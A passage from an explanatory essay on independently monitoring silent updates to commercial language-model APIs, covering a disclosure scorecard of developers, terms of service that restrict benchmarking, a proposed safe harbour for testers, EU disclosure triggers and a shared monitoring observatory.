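
Chishti and colleagues argue that business customers should run the monitoring, because a provider can't anticipate what each application needs and its release notes describe general improvements rather than effects on one customer's formatting or error handling. Tools such as Evidently AI can already detect drift in a model's output, but the customer still has to decide which changes matter and what to do about them. Chishti and colleagues' scheme of grouped tests and thresholds includes a *compatibility gate*, which blocks an update that falls short until someone has reviewed it.

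A gate works if the customer decides when to move to a new snapshot, but it can't block a silent update, because the new version is already answering requests when the test runs. The customer can then only rewrite its prompts, change its workflow or switch to a fallback model. Chishti and colleagues also accept that a customer can't tell whether a difference in behavior came from new weights, a new safety policy, a change in the serving system or chance. Customers have little reason to publish what they find, so many may investigate the same fault separately. But their tests are harder to single out than those of other outsiders, because they come from accounts that already send real work.

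Volunteers have no customers to please, but they pay for the tests themselves, which is why DailyBench stopped. A one-token canary removes most of the expense, but someone still has to repair it whenever an API's rules change.

Companies that sell monitoring can pay staff to run it. But like Project VAIL and AI Stupid Level, they may have a commercial interest in the results, so readers need the models' replies and the scoring rules to check those results.

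Academic researchers developed many of the detection methods, but their studies are temporary. Both field studies of one-token tests ran for less than half a year, and Stanford CRFM no longer actively develops HELM. Universities reward new findings, and a long series of measurements on a stable endpoint produces few of them.

A non-profit such as CAIS, which has published its own analysis of SWE-Bench Pro, can employ permanent staff without selling anything, but it depends on donors. If it also accepts free credits or special access from a provider, the provider can withdraw them after a critical report.

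Public bodies have the most authority, but they don't usually do work like testing dozens of endpoints every hour. A more typical example of their work is the 2026 report on statistical models for AI evaluation from NIST, the US standards agency. Public bodies are better suited to setting standards for monitors and following up serious alarms than to running the canaries themselves.

### The Silent Updates Scorecard

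Providers' disclosures also affect what an outside monitor can conclude. Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard measures disclosure by nine developers and seven inference hosts. Its 29 questions for developers cover version names, changelogs, differences between chatbot and API, the retirement of old models, safety evaluations, reproducibility and support for monitoring. More than 270 pieces of evidence support the scores, including archived pages from up to a year earlier.

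The maximum is 37 points, or 35 for a developer without a comparable chatbot. The last column shows whether the developer's terms of service restrict benchmarking.

| Developer | Points | Share of applicable maximum | Restricts benchmarking |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 23 | 62.2% | Through a clause on competing products |
| Cohere | 22 | 62.9% | Explicitly |
| Anthropic | 20 | 54.1% | Through a clause on competing products |
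| Google | 18 | 48.6% | Through a clause on competing products |
| xAI | 15 | 40.5% | Through a clause on competing products |
| Mistral | 15 | 40.5% | Through a clause on competing products |
| DeepSeek | 15 | 40.5% | No |
| AI21 | 12 | 34.3% | No |
| Meta | 8 | 21.6% | No |

The mean score is 16.4 out of 37 points, or 44%. All nine developers expose versioned names, and eight keep a changelog, but most entries record launches and prices. It isn't clear how many describe changes in the behaviour of existing models, because the same sentence in the paper says "four of nine" and gives the score as 3/9. Only two flag changes that affect safety. None of the seven developers that also run a chatbot discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot uses.

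Seven developers publish numerical results from safety tests, but none lets an outsider tie an API reply to the evaluation of the model that produced it. For example, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 discusses `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main` but doesn't specify which of the API's dated snapshots, such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, the testers used. Anthropic comes closest, stating in its report on Claude Opus 4.7 that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, although some figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards.

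Monitoring can't fill this gap. If a monitor starts on release day and never raises an alarm, that is evidence that the endpoint hasn't changed since then, but not that it matched the evaluated model on the first day.

One person did all the scoring. A co-author checked whether the evidence justified each score but didn't rescore the developers, so nobody knows how often two raters would disagree. The order of OpenAI and Cohere also depends on whether readers compare points or percentages. The finding that no developer offers a link between replies and evaluations is better supported, because Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for counterexamples. A low score can also reflect limited access rather than secrecy. Meta's API, for example, had a waiting list during parts of the study.

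The host scores are less informative because they are based on only four questions. Six hosts scored three out of four, and Fireworks scored two. Replicate, which offers content-hashed versions, got the same score as hosts that don't.

A high score doesn't mean that a developer is easy to monitor. The six developers that restrict benchmarking average 18.8 points, compared with 11.7 for the three that don't.

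### Contracts that restrict testing

Five of the six cases counted are doubtful. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI prohibit using their services for competing products, and Abraham and Bucknall argue that this wording could extend to benchmarking. The clause in the schools edition of Anthropic's terms forbids customers to build a competing product or train competing models, but doesn't mention benchmarking. An academic who publishes a chart of error rates does neither of the forbidden things, so a company that tests models to sell access to the best one has more reason to worry.

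Cohere's *Commercial SaaS Agreement* (2025), which covers its API, explicitly prohibits customers from using the service for "monitoring its availability, performance or functionality" or for benchmarking. Read literally, the clause applies even to a paying customer who checks hourly that the service still works. The same agreement allows Cohere to monitor how customers use the API, change the API without notice and revoke access at any time for any reason.

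Cohere's *Terms of Use* (2022) contain a similar ban and also forbid anyone to register more than one account, so an operator bound by them couldn't spread its tests over several accounts to avoid recognition. Terms that Cohere (2026) updated in July still prohibit benchmarking and competitive analysis. Cohere's *Usage Policy* allows limited exceptions for research, but these might not lift the ban, because it is in the agreement. Among the hosts, Together AI also prohibits benchmarking.

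Abraham and Bucknall argue that competing-product clauses pose a real risk because Anthropic used one in 2025 to revoke OpenAI's access to Claude, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among the concerns. News coverage supports only part of this. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic acted after finding that OpenAI's engineers had used Claude Code while testing GPT-5. OpenAI replied that it had used the API for benchmarking and safety work, which it called standard in the industry.

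The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* adds that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and systematically compared it with its own models on coding, writing and safety questions. Anthropic said it would continue to allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, but didn't say whether OpenAI would still qualify. Because the case involved a direct competitor, it is weak evidence that Anthropic would act against an independent monitor, but it does show that the provider decides what benchmarking is acceptable.

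A change of ownership can also end access. In June 2025, Anthropic cut most of the coding tool Windsurf's access to its models after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf. A monitoring company could lose its accounts in the same way if a competitor of the provider offered to buy it.

Providers have understandable reasons for these clauses. A competitor could collect replies in bulk to train its own model. Computing capacity is limited, which Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan gave as one reason for the Windsurf decision. Badly designed tests can also do unfair damage, as the headlines about GPT-4 and prime numbers showed in 2023. But these reasons justify narrower rules than a ban on all monitoring. An hourly one-token canary produces 8,760 tokens a year, which is too few to train a competing model and takes almost no capacity. A provider could prohibit training on its output and limit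 the volume of requests while still permitting such tests.

### A safe harbour for good-faith testing

A *safe harbour* is a rule that protects people from legal action if they meet certain conditions. Abraham and Bucknall propose one for good-faith benchmarking for governance, auditing or academic research. They point to comparable protections in copyright law, financial regulation and the treatment of whistleblowers. To qualify, testers might have to disclose their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider within a fixed period.

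The condition about commercial aims would protect universities, volunteers and non-profits, but it could exclude MarginLab and Project VAIL, which now do much of the regular monitoring. It might also exclude a business that tests an API because its own product depends on it. Conditions on conduct would work better. The law could protect anyone who publishes their method, stays within a request limit and doesn't train a model on the replies, whether or not they earn money from the work.

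Notifying the provider after collecting the data but before publishing it would let the provider respond without giving it a chance to treat the tests differently. If testers had to give notice before they started, the provider would know which accounts to watch.

Protection from lawsuits also isn't enough to keep the monitor running if the provider can still revoke access for any reason, as Cohere reserves the right to do. A safe harbour would have to forbid providers from retaliating through account closures and special rate limits as well.

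### Which changes should a provider have to disclose?

A right to test would not oblige a provider to announce its changes. European rules refer to "material" or "substantial" changes, terms that Abraham and Bucknall criticise as too vague. The European Commission's guidelines give a rough threshold based on the computing used to modify a model, but it applies mainly to fine-tuning. It would not cover the instruction that Anthropic added to Claude Code in April 2026, because adding it required no training.

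Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers. Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets duties for the most capable general-purpose models, and Article 25 determines when someone who modifies an AI system takes on a provider's duties.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in benchmark scores or refusals, or a new dangerous capability | Repeat the full evaluation under Article 55, and possibly reconsider the status under Article 25 | Scores and refusals, with enough runs |
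| Drift | Replies to a large set of prompts move beyond a calibrated threshold | Update the documentation | Most shifts, with a fingerprint |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, classifiers, retrieval, routing, tools, reasoning budget or tokenizer | Log the change within a fixed period | Only changes that affect the replies tested |

The paper offers its thresholds only as illustrations and concedes the main objection to them, that providers could tune their models to the chosen tests.

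A provider could also stay below a threshold without any tuning. Suppose the capability trigger is a drop of five points from the previous version. Four updates that each lower the score by three points would lower it by 12 in total without setting off the trigger. Comparing every version with the last one that went through a full evaluation would solve this.

The rule would also have to specify the number of runs. A provider that ran only 200 could miss a drop of several points and truthfully report that it had found no significant decline.

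The drift trigger's sensitivity is hard to set. Chauvin and colleagues' field rule counted only large shifts and found less than one suspected change per endpoint per year, which would produce too few notices to burden anyone. Their laboratory methods could detect fine-tuning on a single example, but a trigger that sensitive would flood the public with notices about changes no user would spot.

The component trigger is the hardest to evade by tuning, because it doesn't depend on test results. It does depend on the provider keeping an honest log, which an outside monitor could help check. If the monitor detects a change on a particular day and the log has no entry near that date, the public can ask the provider about that specific change.

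Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist because the triggers would raise their costs, expose them to more audits and limit their freedom to change the service quietly. They reply that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have rules on disclosing and re-evaluating modifications. The comparison shows that such rules are possible in technical industries, but not how well they would suit a service whose software may change every week.

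### What the law and the companies' pledges provide

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access through the API or by other means, including the source code. It may use this power when the documents it has received are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. A private monitor has much weaker powers, but the Commission decides whether and when to use its own. The Act also gives providers monitoring duties, but these are not an outside check on the served API.

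California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. It requires developers to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, and large developers must describe to what extent outside evaluators were involved. It doesn't require an independent audit, and a report published at release doesn't cover later silent updates. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

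*We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for third-party evaluators embedded in AI companies. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to this and that Sam Altman had pledged that OpenAI would match it. An evaluator inside a company could compare the weights and system prompt in use with those that went through safety testing, which would close the gap that the Scorecard found. But the pledges are voluntary, and the essay is about the pace of development, not the stability of services already on sale. The evaluators would help API customers only if their terms gave them access to the production system after release and the right to publish their findings.

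None of these laws or pledges requires anyone to test the served API continuously. But they could make continuous testing more effective, because a public record of dated changes would give the Commission or an embedded evaluator something specific to investigate.

### A shared observatory

In *You've Changed*, Dima and colleagues suggest that developers could automatically collect model-generated text and share it through "community-run LLM observatories" to reduce the cost to each developer. They give the idea one sentence and leave open who would pay, who would decide what to publish and how providers could respond.

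Sharing would save developers a lot of money if they used the study's method. In the study, 22,000 texts from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct came to about 6.2 million tokens. At $12 per million output tokens, one collection costs about $75. Weekly collections from 20 endpoints would cost about $78,000 a year, too much for most developers to pay alone.

With cheaper methods, the requests are no longer the main expense. The canaries and weekly suites for 20 endpoints would cost about $5,700 a year by the estimate above. If an observatory also employed one engineer for $150,000, requests would make up less than 4% of its budget, and fifty members could cover the total for about $3,100 each. The better argument for an observatory today is that it could employ someone to keep the series going, investigate alarms and deal with providers. Members would still need to test their own applications, because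 shared prompts can't cover each company's requirements.

**Funding** is difficult because companies can read a public dashboard without paying for it. The observatory could sell early alerts to members, but the public would then learn of faults later. Grants or public money would avoid this, provided they lasted several years, since a monitor that closes after one year has collected little more than a baseline. Money or free credits from providers would create a conflict of interest. Capping each funder's share of the budget would help the observatory survive the loss of one.

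Governance has to protect the observatory from its members as well as from providers. Members may want to avoid embarrassing a provider they rely on, or to embarrass one they compete with. Providers' employees could point out mistakes in the tests but should have no vote on which tests to run or which results to publish. Staff should disclose their financial ties, as Gao and colleagues did. A loose community would also need a legal entity that can hold money, sign API contracts and answer complaints.

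If 50 member companies each sent a few of the shared prompts from their own accounts, the tests could also be harder to recognise. Members should send only the observatory's prompts, never their customers' text. They would need contracts that permit the testing, so a safe harbour would greatly help an observatory.

The observatory should set its **publication rules** before it has its first result. It should report periods without alarms as well as the alarms, along with the number of runs, the settings and the false-alarm rate on a self-hosted control. It should report a change and a degradation as separate findings, and keep corrections visible next to the original claim.

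The provider's **right of reply** should depend on the observatory's claim. The observatory could publish confirmed changes immediately, because many faults would be over within a week and reporting a change does not in itself accuse anyone. Before claiming that a model has got worse or that a host has swapped it, the observatory could send the provider its evidence and allow, say, five working days for an answer. It could share any private test items under a confidentiality agreement.

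Providers' replies can be valuable, as when Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware. But several providers gave Chauvin and colleagues no explanation for suspected changes. Providers should therefore be able to correct a report and have their explanation published beside the finding, but they should not be able to delay publication by not replying.
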